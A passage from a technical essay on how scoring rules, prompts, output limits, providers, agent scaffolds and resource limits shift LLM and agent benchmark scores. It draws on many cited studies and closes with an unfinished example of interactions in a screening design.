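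The mistake is easier to miss on other models. When Verma repeated the comparison, the gap was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B. A score of 21 per cent would make most people check their software, but a model that loses 12.6 points looks like a weaker model. Verma recommends checking a small sample by hand for each new model family, to confirm that the software reads the position where the answer appears.

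Likelihood scoring is still in use. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) used it to score models on a new quiz benchmark in six languages, and left chat templates out of the main experiments because some of the models had none. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) argues for the method because no extraction rule can fail, repeated runs give the same result, and the order and phrasing of the options have less influence.

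Neither generated-text scoring nor likelihood scoring consistently gives models higher scores. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 31B scored 45.7 per cent from generated text and 86.6 per cent by likelihood, while Qwen3.6 35B scored 85.9 and 59.2 per cent. In Parupudi's grid, by contrast, the Gemma 4 models did badly under likelihood scoring. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the scoring method by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

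Verma also found that the order of worked examples can have a large effect on the score. Qwen3 8B answered 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples in five different orders, and its score ranged from 35.8 to 69.8 per cent. The benchmark's own order gave the lowest score. This result covers one model and five of the 120 possible orders, so it doesn't show that example order usually matters this much.

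### Reading the answer

Verma also applied three extraction rules to the same saved text, Qwen3 8B's answers to the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K.

| Extraction rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Take the last number in the response | 90.4% |
| Take the number after a marker of four hash signs | 87.9% |
| Look for phrases such as "answer is", or a closing equals sign, before falling back on the last number | 54.6% |

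The loosest rule gave the lowest score because its patterns also matched intermediate steps in the arithmetic. The marker rule missed correct answers when the model gave its final value after the marked one. Verma checked the extracted answers only against the benchmark's, not against a human reading of each response, so the rule with the highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate.

Extraction can't recover an answer that the model never reached. When Verma limited the same model to eight tokens, it scored 0.08 per cent on GSM8K. With 256 tokens, 59 per cent of its responses were cut off and it scored 51.6 per cent. With 512, it scored 92.0 per cent. Going from 1,024 tokens to 4,096 changed only seven of the 1,319 final answers and did not improve the score. A ruggedness test comparing 256 and 512 tokens would find an effect of about 40 points and one comparing 1,024 and 4,096 would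 find none, though both results would be correct for the range they cover.

A strict rule for extracting answers can lower some models' scores more than others', which distorts comparisons between them. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 open models to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, and compared a pattern-matching rule with a language model's judgement of whether the answer was correct. Human markers agreed with the language model on 97.5 per cent of a sample of 3,212 judgements. On multiple-choice questions, the rule changed the scores of the four Gemma 3 models by at most 0.3 points, but it lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 23.8 points and moved it down about 18 places in the ranking.

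Nearly all of Qwen's loss came after extraction. The rule usually found a final answer, but the answer did not match the reference exactly. Llama 3 70B lost 30.4 points on mathematics problems, 29.0 of them from responses in which the rule found no final answer. An evaluator who counts only responses with no extracted answer would therefore miss nearly all of Qwen's loss.

Other studies also find that answer extraction fails mostly on a few models or languages. In *ABCD* (2026), rules for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, could extract answers from about 98 per cent of most models' outputs. For two DeepSeek models, the main rule worked on only 70 to 80 per cent, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available rule for a multilingual version of GSM8K that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros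 after it. The rule would change a correct German answer of "1.000", which means one thousand, to 1. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that the model performs worse in German.

A change of prompt can also seem to help a model when it only makes the answers easier for software to extract. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) studied how models respond to compressed prompts, and checked how many answers its software could extract in 80 combinations of model, question set and condition. In 45 of them, the software could extract fewer than 95 per cent of the answers to the uncompressed prompts. In the worst case, with a Claude Sonnet model, it could extract only 3.7 per cent, which made compression appear to raise the model's score by 5 points. The paper does not report gains in accuracy where the software could extract less than 95 per cent of these answers, a rule that other evaluators could easily copy.

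### Is prompt sensitivity real?

These failures suggest that much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity may come from scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make this case most directly in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the responses with both the usual automatic methods and a language model as judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched.

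On a difficult part of ARC, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates under the usual method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models were also more consistent across templates with the judge. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, Hua and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.30 with the usual method and 0.92 with the judge.

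The usual method for multiple-choice questions was likelihood scoring, so switching to the judge also meant switching to generated answers, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The lowest score, 25 per cent, is the expected score from guessing among four options, and several of the templates replaced lettered options with numbered ones. This suggests a mismatch like the one in Verma's MMLU test, although Hua and colleagues don't report one.

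Their open-ended benchmarks are better evidence about rigid matching. For questions about long stories, the usual method counts the words that an answer shares with the reference, so "fifty years" earns only half credit when the reference is "50 years". Rankings were more similar across templates with the judge (0.87) than with this method (0.59). The judge was unnecessary for mathematics problems, because the usual method already recognises equivalent expressions and its rankings were just as stable (0.96 for both).

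The judge did not remove all the variation. On GPQA-Diamond, the similarity of rankings among the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. People also marked one model's answers to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark, using all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. On GPQA-Diamond the figure was 52 per cent, so whether this model got a mark depended on the wording for almost half of the hard questions. The average scores stayed stable because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out, as in Ku's shuffled test.

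Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in two older models. For Llama 2 7B, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 14 points to 2 when the judge replaced the usual scoring method. Scoring may therefore explain part of the variation measured in the 2023 and 2024 studies, though anyone who used the same scoring methods would have seen scores vary too. For a ruggedness test, the dispute matters mainly because the remedy depends on the cause. A benchmark's developers should improve the scorer if rigid matching causes the differences, but they need to prescribe the prompt or average over several if the model really does answer differently.

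Replacing a rule with a judge also adds a new prompt, the one given to the judge. *JudgeSense* (2026) objects to Hua and colleagues' argument on the grounds that even if a judge makes a benchmark less sensitive to prompts, someone still has to measure the judge's own sensitivity. Hua and colleagues tried a second judge on the ARC questions, and no model's average score changed by more than 0.8 points. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), by contrast, two judges chose between pairs of responses under two judging prompts with the same meaning. One judge preferred the same response under both prompts for eight of ten questions, and the other for seven. Ten questions are very few, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking a response against a known answer. A judge with a reference answer is probably much more consistent, but developers should confirm that for each new benchmark.

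### Prompts and reasoning models

Epoch AI believes that prompts make little difference when modern reasoning models answer simple benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond. Part of its evidence is the test of prompts and temperatures mentioned earlier, which used a gpt-oss model set to high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent. This difference was not statistically significant, and it was about as large as the difference between repeat runs of a single implementation. But the test had only 198 questions, so it could not have ruled out an effect of several points.

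Ku's law school questions provide stronger evidence, because there were more of them and Ku tested directly for equivalence. The eight reasoning models answered under three prompts: the bare question, a long prompt that gave the model the role of an expert tutor and a method to follow, and an instruction to reply with only one letter. The tests showed equivalence within 2 points in all nine comparisons between prompts for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and in eight of the nine for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

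These models scored about 98 per cent, so prompts had little room to raise their scores, although a bad prompt could still have lowered them. QwQ-32B had more room to improve, but scored 93.2 or 93.3 per cent under every prompt. The two smallest models passed none of the equivalence tests, but their scores also moved by no more than 1.5 points. They failed because their answers varied too much for 1,037 questions to establish equivalence.

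Ku's results also show that a small question set can easily give misleading results. On a separate test of 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53 per cent with the bare prompt and 70 per cent when told to reply with only a letter, and the differences between the three prompts were statistically significant. On the 1,037 questions, the same two prompts gave scores of 63.2 and 62.7 per cent.

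Parupudi's large effects and Ku's tiny ones are compatible because the experiments differed in almost every relevant way. Ku's models could reason at length before answering, and every prompt showed all the options. Parupudi's models could output only eight tokens, and the prompts used for likelihood scoring didn't show the options. It is reasonable to expect small prompt effects when a strong reasoning model has a generous output limit and the software can read its answers. The evidence doesn't justify the same confidence about small models, short output limits or likelihood scoring.

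Prompts can still matter when the required answer has a complicated form. Berriche and colleagues tried three prompt styles on the task of listing the attack techniques described in a report. Across ten models, scores differed by up to 40 points between styles, with a median difference of 7. The software read only the last line of each response, so a model could lose credit if it named the right techniques in its reasoning but left them out of that line.

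### Failed calls and cut-off answers

Even with the prompt and the extraction rule fixed, scores can depend on which company runs the model. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs for each. Every model's score differed between providers, some more than others. Epoch AI considers the provider the largest source of variation in benchmark results, especially for open models.

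Some of the differences came from the failed calls and cut-off outputs described earlier. Several providers rejected requests when too many arrived, particularly for GLM-4.6, which was new at the time. Epoch AI counted persistent errors as wrong answers, which substantially lowered some providers' scores. If a provider failed on one request in ten, a true score of 77 per cent would appear as about 69 per cent.

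The lower figure is useful to someone choosing a provider but is a poor measure of the model. Providers also handled GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Evaluators are therefore most likely to publish a faulty score in the first weeks after a model's release, when interest in its scores is highest.

Leaving unreadable responses out of a score can be worse than counting them as wrong. In one cybersecurity task that Berriche and colleagues examined, the official scoring divides correct answers by readable answers instead of by all questions. The software could read only two of Gemma 4 31B's 1,000 responses, and both were correct, so the model scored 100 per cent. Counting the unreadable responses as wrong gave 0.2 per cent. When Berriche and colleagues used a common procedure with a more flexible way of reading answers, the model scored 70.9 per cent.

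They also found a benchmark on which GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 per cent. The benchmark limited output to five tokens, but the service that ran the model required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The scoring software then searched the error messages for answer letters and occasionally found the right one. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4 per cent.

Failures this large were rare, and the same settings usually had much smaller effects. On one benchmark, changing the extraction rule moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3 points. Switching between likelihood scoring and generated answers changed scores by up to 40.9 points, with a median of 2.8. An evaluator who screens settings on a single model could therefore find only small effects and miss that the harness cannot parse another model's answers.

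## How much do scaffolds, time limits and computing resources change agents' scores?

A model answering exam questions only produces text, but an agent also runs programs and installs software on the evaluator's computers, reads the error messages and tries again. It usually works inside a container, a sealed-off software environment with its own files and a share of a machine's memory and processing power. If the agent uses too much memory, the machine can shut the container down, and if it takes too long, the harness ends the attempt. The environment is therefore part of the test, because it affects which solutions can succeed.

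Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as a timed exam with an instruction, a container, a reference solution, tests that grade the result, and limits on time, memory and processors. The people who contributed the 89 tasks in version 2.0 based these limits on their own use of resources, and some limits were so tight that even a correct solution could fail.

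Faults in the containers also affect scores. Buchanan and colleagues report that the AI company Z.ai repaired the containers of all 89 tasks so that they would work with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. For example, a missing software package had been crashing the agent. These repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4 to 57.9 per cent. In one task, the software ran so many jobs in parallel that it used up the memory, so Z.ai had to limit the number of processor cores it could see. A machine with more cores could therefore have made that task harder.

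### Memory and processing power

The best evidence on computing resources comes from a 2026 experiment described in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. The company had noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard, and that as many as 6 per cent of tasks were failing because of container errors. Anthropic's system treated each task's specified resources as both a guarantee and a ceiling, so even a brief spike in memory use could shut a container down. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed the specification temporarily. Both teams used the same specification, which did not include rules for enforcing it.

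Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement (1×) to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It gives figures for three of them:

| Resource limit | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× the specification | 5.8% | – |
| 3× the specification | 2.1% | Just under 2 points higher |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

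Up to about 3×, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. This hardly changed the success rate, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

Above 3×, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from approaches that work only with plenty of resources, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive tests. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a standard set of data-science software. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory.

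The result of a two-level ruggedness test would have depended on which levels the evaluator chose. Comparing 1× with 3× would have shown a small, non-significant effect, and the evaluator would have called the benchmark rugged, whereas comparing 1× with no limit would have shown a 6-point effect, significant at the 1 per cent level. A few extra runs at an intermediate level would show roughly where the increase begins.

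Extra resources may affect scores even between 1× and 3×. Anthropic reports a p-value of 0.40, meaning that if resources had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 40 per cent of the time. Assuming an ordinary two-sided test, the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2 to +6 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Specifying both numbers is a clear improvement, but almost any ceiling would pass a small, noisy test. An equivalence test, with a margin set in advance, would be a safer way to choose the ceiling.

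The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a less demanding benchmark. Anthropic ran 227 of its problems ten times each, and giving the agent five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The company also noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when many people are using them, but it did not measure this.

### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

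Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, released in August 2026. They report that they ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected agents to need, then chose limits that did not affect the final results. They also gave every task the same 8-hour time limit. Leading models now rarely or never run out of time, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or responses that exceed the output-token limit.

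Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes reached both the time limit and the output-token limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and its working time varied widely. An option that raises the output limit to 128,000 tokens might have helped, but the maintainers had not switched it on. A limit that is generous for most models can therefore lower the score of one that works slowly or writes a lot, so developers need to include such models when they set limits.

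The announcement doesn't show how much the new limits alone changed scores. Version 4.0 also removed eight tasks and repaired 19, and those changes could contribute to any difference between a model's scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0.

### Time limits

In Buchanan and colleagues' tests of Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of the failed attempts ran out of time. The share ranged from 18 per cent with Gemini CLI, Google's scaffold, to 68 per cent with Claude Code, although the two scaffolds ran different models. More time might not have helped, since an agent that timed out may have been making no progress. The harness grades whatever work the agent has left when time runs out, and 11.8 per cent of the graded timeouts passed.

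Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits for some of the agents to as much as 32 times the original length. At the longest limit, few runs timed out except those of the small Qwen 3.5 models. With more time, the agents solved more tasks but still left some unsolved, and the smaller models' results levelled off sooner.

The extra time also closed most of the gap between two scaffolds. Under the standard limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's common scaffold. For GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5 with the longer limits. Codex mainly lets these models finish sooner, but someone who saw only the standard scores might conclude that it lets them solve problems they otherwise couldn't.

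A longer time limit can improve one result but not another. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), coding agents wrote mocks, which stand in for parts of a program during testing. With a 600-second limit, more than 90 per cent of the agents' code ran, far more than with short limits, but the code that ran did not become more faithful to the real program. Between 300 and 600 seconds, the fidelity score rose slightly for one type of Java mock, from 83.6 to 84.0, and fell for another, from 68.8 to 61.7. Fidelity looked fairly high at 60 seconds, but only because so little code ran that the researchers were scoring a small and unusual selection. An evaluator who recorded only fidelity would have missed the time limit's main effect, which was on how much code ran.

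### Step limits and tool timeouts

Researchers have tested step limits more often than time limits. In many of their results, the score rises steeply as the limit increases, then levels off. In *ESI-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in which the agent explores a scene, Gemini 3.1 improved quickly as the limit rose from 5 to 15 steps. Its accuracy was nearly flat after 30 steps and fell slightly after 40. In *EpiBench* (2026), which tests research tasks, agents did better with ten tool calls than with five, but gained little or nothing more with 15. Evaluators therefore need to control a step limit more tightly where the score is still rising steeply than where it has levelled off.

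Scores can stop rising at a different step limit for each model. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, raised the limit from 20 steps to 40. Claude Opus 5, which had reached the 20-step limit in only 0.5 per cent of cases, gained 1.8 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash had reached it in 89.2 per cent of rounds, and its score rose from 3 to 13 per cent. It still reached the 40-step limit in 44.1 per cent of rounds, often because it reread files and repeated commands.

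If an agent often reaches its step limit, that is only weak evidence that the limit is too low. *SCOPE* (2025) gave an agent 50 per cent more steps on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and its score rose only from 32.7 to 33.1 per cent. Across GAIA and a second benchmark, the number of times the agent reached the limit fell from 255 to 250.

*SceneActBench* (2026) compared step limits by saving an agent's work at several points in a run and scoring each version. This takes much less computing than a separate run for each limit, but it assumes that an agent limited to 10 steps would begin the same way as one allowed 150. Between 10 and 150 steps, overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the configuration. Scores on tasks involving camera placement rose by 51.3 points on average, while scores on another group of tasks changed by −3.0 to +6.1 points.

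That assumption fails if agents know their limit and plan around it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports that agents with a limit of 120 commands tended to use them all on exploration and submit nothing. The researchers fixed this by showing the agent a running count of the commands it had used. *ProgramBench* (2026) describes a harness that warns the agent when fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain. A written procedure should therefore specify both the limits and what the agent is told about them.

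*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) comes closest to a ruggedness test of these limits. It ran each combination of three step limits (25, 50 and 150) and two output-token limits (1,024 and 4,096) three times on 30 problems. The model gpt-oss-120b solved 27 to 29 problems every time. In its first run with the standard limits of 50 steps and 1,024 tokens, nemotron-3-ultra solved only 21, its lowest result under any of the limits. When the researchers repeated that run twice, the model solved 27 both times, although by then it was running on different computers. With only one run per combination, the researchers would have reported an effect of the limits that was mostly variation between runs. The limits still mattered, because a limit had stopped the run in 59 of nemotron-3-ultra's 71 failures.

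No published study appears to have tested a range of tool timeouts while keeping the model and other settings fixed. Existing studies suggest levels to try. With mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source scaffold, *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* allows 2 minutes per command and *ProgramBench* allows 3. The effect may be small for agents that can avoid the timeout. *ProgramBench* notes that a model can start a long job in the background and check its output later, but a model that doesn't do this will lose the work.

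Other limits on the same scaffold vary more widely. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) allows 250 steps instead of 120. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* sets a cost limit of $5 and a total time limit of 2,400 seconds, whereas *SpecPath* (2026) sets limits of $0.25 and 1,200 seconds. These studies use different tasks, so not all of these values would suit one benchmark. But the differences show that a paper that names only its scaffold leaves much of its procedure unspecified.

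### Context limits and cut-off responses

As an agent works, its record of commands and results grows and may eventually exceed the model's context limit. Some scaffolds then replace older material with a summary, which developers call compaction. Others delete the older material, and others stop.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent, which stops when the context window is full, with Claude Code and OpenCode, which summarise the context instead. On 45 of the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its context in 11 attempts with mini-SWE-agent and in at most one with either of the others. The overflows probably lowered mini-SWE-agent's score only slightly, because most occurred on problems the model also failed with the other two scaffolds.

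The limit on the length of a single response had a larger effect. On a separate set of 445 problems, the same model scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other scaffolds. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han then raised the limit and reran the 73 problems where a response had reached it in any OpenCode attempt. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase fits their explanation that the limit lowered OpenCode's score, but it was not statistically significant.

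These comparisons mostly concern how a scaffold handles a full context. Published work also seems to lack a controlled sweep of the context limit itself, with the handling method fixed. It would be worth varying when the scaffold starts to summarise in such a sweep, because Buchanan and colleagues found that Terminus-2 sometimes summarised too late to leave room for another step. They made it start much earlier for two of the models.

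### How much the scaffold changes a model's score

Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs on the same benchmark varied much less, by 2 to 6 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher with a scaffold from its developer, xAI, than with the open-source SWE-agent. A comparison of three scaffolds on GAIA, cited in *Mingbird* (2026), found differences of up to 28 points for the same model.

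*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared a general-purpose scaffold with scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 to run and another cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only 2 points. The two combinations also used different models, so the difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

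A faulty scaffold can also change scores. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold supplied with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, contained real test problems among its worked examples, and they discarded the results. On another benchmark, the task required agents to leave the answer blank if they could not find the information, but the scaffold required them to give an answer and record the failure separately. Some models followed the scaffold's instruction and wrote an explanation in the answer field, which lowered their scores.

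Liu and Han doubt that scaffolds usually make much difference. They point out that most earlier comparisons ran each combination only once, and that some scaffolds were poorly connected to the benchmark. In one study they cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with minimal connecting software and 73.4 per cent with a full version.

In their own experiment, they ran seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with the same settings. On the 45 hard problems, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13 per cent of problems, from pass to fail or the reverse. Changing the scaffold also changed 13 per cent, while changing the model changed 26 per cent. On the larger set, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. The 90 per cent interval was −0.9 to +1.2, which rules out an average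 difference of 2 points between these two scaffolds.

Repeating the runs also prevented a false alarm. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds' scores on the larger set were within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

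The average differences are small, but some individual models show large ones. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard problems. Epoch AI's figures are the largest differences it found, so they don't conflict with a small average. An evaluator can reasonably expect two well-connected, widely used coding scaffolds to give similar scores for many models, but needs to check each model before relying on this.

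### ARC-AGI-3 with and without memory

Scores differ much more when a scaffold controls what the model can remember. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives two reasons. The official setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used about one-sixth as many output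 tokens. OpenAI gives scores only for the two changes together. Testing all four combinations of the old and new settings would have shown how much each change contributed.

The organisation behind the benchmark later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and an adapted setup, which also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long records. The results at each level of reasoning effort were:

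| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The headline comparison was between the best scores under each setup, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. Those scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, so the gap reflects both the setup and the effort. At equal effort, the two setups' scores differ by 36 to 80 points.

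The gap remained with a newer model. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent (ARC Prize, *Results*). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it needed the adapted setup to reach that score, and that the two setups' scores differed by roughly 30 points for the same model.

The two organisations disagree about which setup gives the better measurement. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products, because they match how people use the model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its standard setup by arguing that all models should face the same conditions, without settings specific to one provider. Both positions are reasonable, because the two scores measure different things. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with clear labels.

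### A scaffold that does the model's work

A scaffold can also help so much that the model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The agent has to retry failed requests, remove duplicates, leave out summary rows and submit the cleaned records.

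They compared three levels of help:

- With full help, the scaffold did all of this work and the model only filled in a few blanks.
- With partial help, the scaffold collected the pages and wrote the final file, while the model decided whether to retry or skip a failed request.
- With no help, the model made all the decisions and wrote out the records itself.

On the benchmark's original leaderboard, where agents had full help, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5. A simple script that used no language model scored 96.8.

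Zhang and colleagues then ran seven models on one task with full help and with no help, five times each, and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. With full help, all seven submitted identical files and got a perfect score of 1.0. With no help, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored 1.0, but GPT-4o fell to 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to 0. The tests with partial help revealed little, because the models never chose to skip a request in 120 attempts.

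The version with full help would probably do very well in a ruggedness test, because changing the temperature or the prompt's wording could hardly affect the score if the model makes no important decisions. A score that is stable across settings is therefore useful only if it still changes when you test a better or worse model.

Without the help, scores still depended on more than decision-making, because models also had to write out and submit the data. Llama 3.3 70B collected about 83 per cent of the records with partial help but submitted an empty file with none. Its zero therefore reflects a failure at this step rather than bad decisions about the unreliable service. Zhang and colleagues also excluded a task that required the model to write out 750 records, because no model could fit them into one submission.

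There were smaller signs of the same problem on τ-bench. One model's success rate changed by up to 0.267 across the benchmark's four standard scaffolds. With only 15 tasks per combination, that is a difference of four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

### Is a new scaffold a small change?

Evaluators use different scaffolds, so when the written procedure doesn't specify one, changing the scaffold is the kind of realistic variation Youden wanted. But Youden also wanted the changes to act almost independently, and changing the scaffold can violate that condition. For GPT 5.4 on Terminal-Bench, the scaffold's effect depended heavily on the time limit.

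Replacing the scaffold can have little effect on what an agent does. Liu and Han compared which files an agent edited in two attempts at the same problem, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of files. The average similarity was 0.80 when nothing changed, 0.79 when the scaffold changed and 0.74 when the model changed. Changes within a scaffold also made little difference. Removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, removing its command-line access, or using a release from a year earlier each left Claude Opus 5 within one problem of its usual results on the hard set. However, this check used only 45 problems, so it could have missed an effect of several points.

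Zhang and colleagues offer a rule that helps distinguish a change of setting from a change of test: a score supports a claim about a model only if the model makes the decisions that the claim is about. By extension, two scaffolds belong in the same ruggedness test if both leave those decisions to the model. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent both do so for the claim that a model can repair software. For the claim that a model can handle an unreliable data service, a scaffold that gives full help and one that gives none don't both leave the relevant decisions to the model, so their scores need separate labels.

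ARC-AGI-3's developers have to decide what the benchmark is meant to measure before anyone can say whether the choice of setup is a fault in the procedure. If it is meant to measure whether a model can decide for itself what to remember, the adapted setup is a different test. If it is meant to measure how well a model plays with the memory features the model's developer provides, the standard setup removes part of the system being tested.

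If the written procedure prescribes one scaffold, an evaluator can test small changes within it, such as a different release, response limit, tool timeout or point at which it summarises old material. If the procedure permits two scaffolds, the evaluator can run the eight-run design once with each, varying only the settings they share. These 16 runs show whether those settings affect the score more in one scaffold than in the other.

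## What happens when settings interact with each other or with the model?

A small screening design gives trustworthy results only if its settings hardly interact. For example, the effect of the answer-extraction rule must be about the same whether the output-token limit is high or low. ASTM International makes this assumption in its standard and warns that interactions become more likely as the two levels of each setting get further apart.

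Chemists defend the assumption with Youden's argument that small changes act almost independently. An older edition of the ASTM standard relies on the same argument, and Vander Heyden and colleagues consider interactions between pairs of settings negligible in a robustness test. There is a mathematical reason for this. Suppose the result changes smoothly with two quantities, *x* and *y*, which the chemist moves by *h* and *k* on either side of their nominal values. Then, approximately,

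effect of *x* = 2*h* × slope

interaction of *x* and *y* = 2*h* × *k* × rate at which the slope changes with *y*

where the slope is the change in the result for each unit of *x*. Halving both intervals halves the effects of *x* and *y*, but it cuts their interaction to a quarter.

Box and Meyer (1985), in *Some New Ideas in the Analysis of Screening Designs*, justify small designs by "factor sparsity", meaning that few of the settings matter. If only two of seven settings have any effect, the analyst can ignore the other five columns, and the eight runs cover every combination of those two settings twice.

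Neither argument carries over safely to a harness. An evaluator can't halve the distance between two extraction rules, because they have no midpoint. Levels taken from other teams' practice can also be far apart. Scores also depend on a chain of steps, because an answer earns credit only if the model finishes it and the scorer can read it. Suppose a model knows every answer, and the low output limit and the strict extraction rule each lose 10 per cent of the answers independently. The lenient rule then adds nearly the same amount at both limits, 9 points at the low one and 10 at the high one. If each loses half of the answers, the lenient rule adds 25 points at the low limit and 50 at the high one. Interactions between such steps therefore grow as the steps lose more answers.

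### A false temperature effect

In the invented eight-run example, lenient extraction (B) added 6 points, a higher output-token limit (E) added 4, and temperature (D) had no effect. Suppose lenient extraction helps less when the limit is high. This could easily happen, because when the limit cuts off a response before the prescribed answer line, only the lenient rule can find an answer given earlier in the response. A high limit cuts off fewer responses, so the lenient rule has fewer of these answers to find.

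If lenient extraction adds 9 points at the low limit and 3 points at the high limit, its average effect is still 6 points. Statisticians define the interaction as half the difference between the two effects, (3 − 9) ÷ 2, or −3 points. To calculate it from the table, they multiply the signs of B and E in each run and treat the resulting column of signs like any other setting's column.

The table shows the new scores. The last column gives the scores from eight further runs in which the evaluator reverses every sign.

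| Run | B | E | B × E | D | Score | Score with all signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | − | 73.5 | 63.5 |
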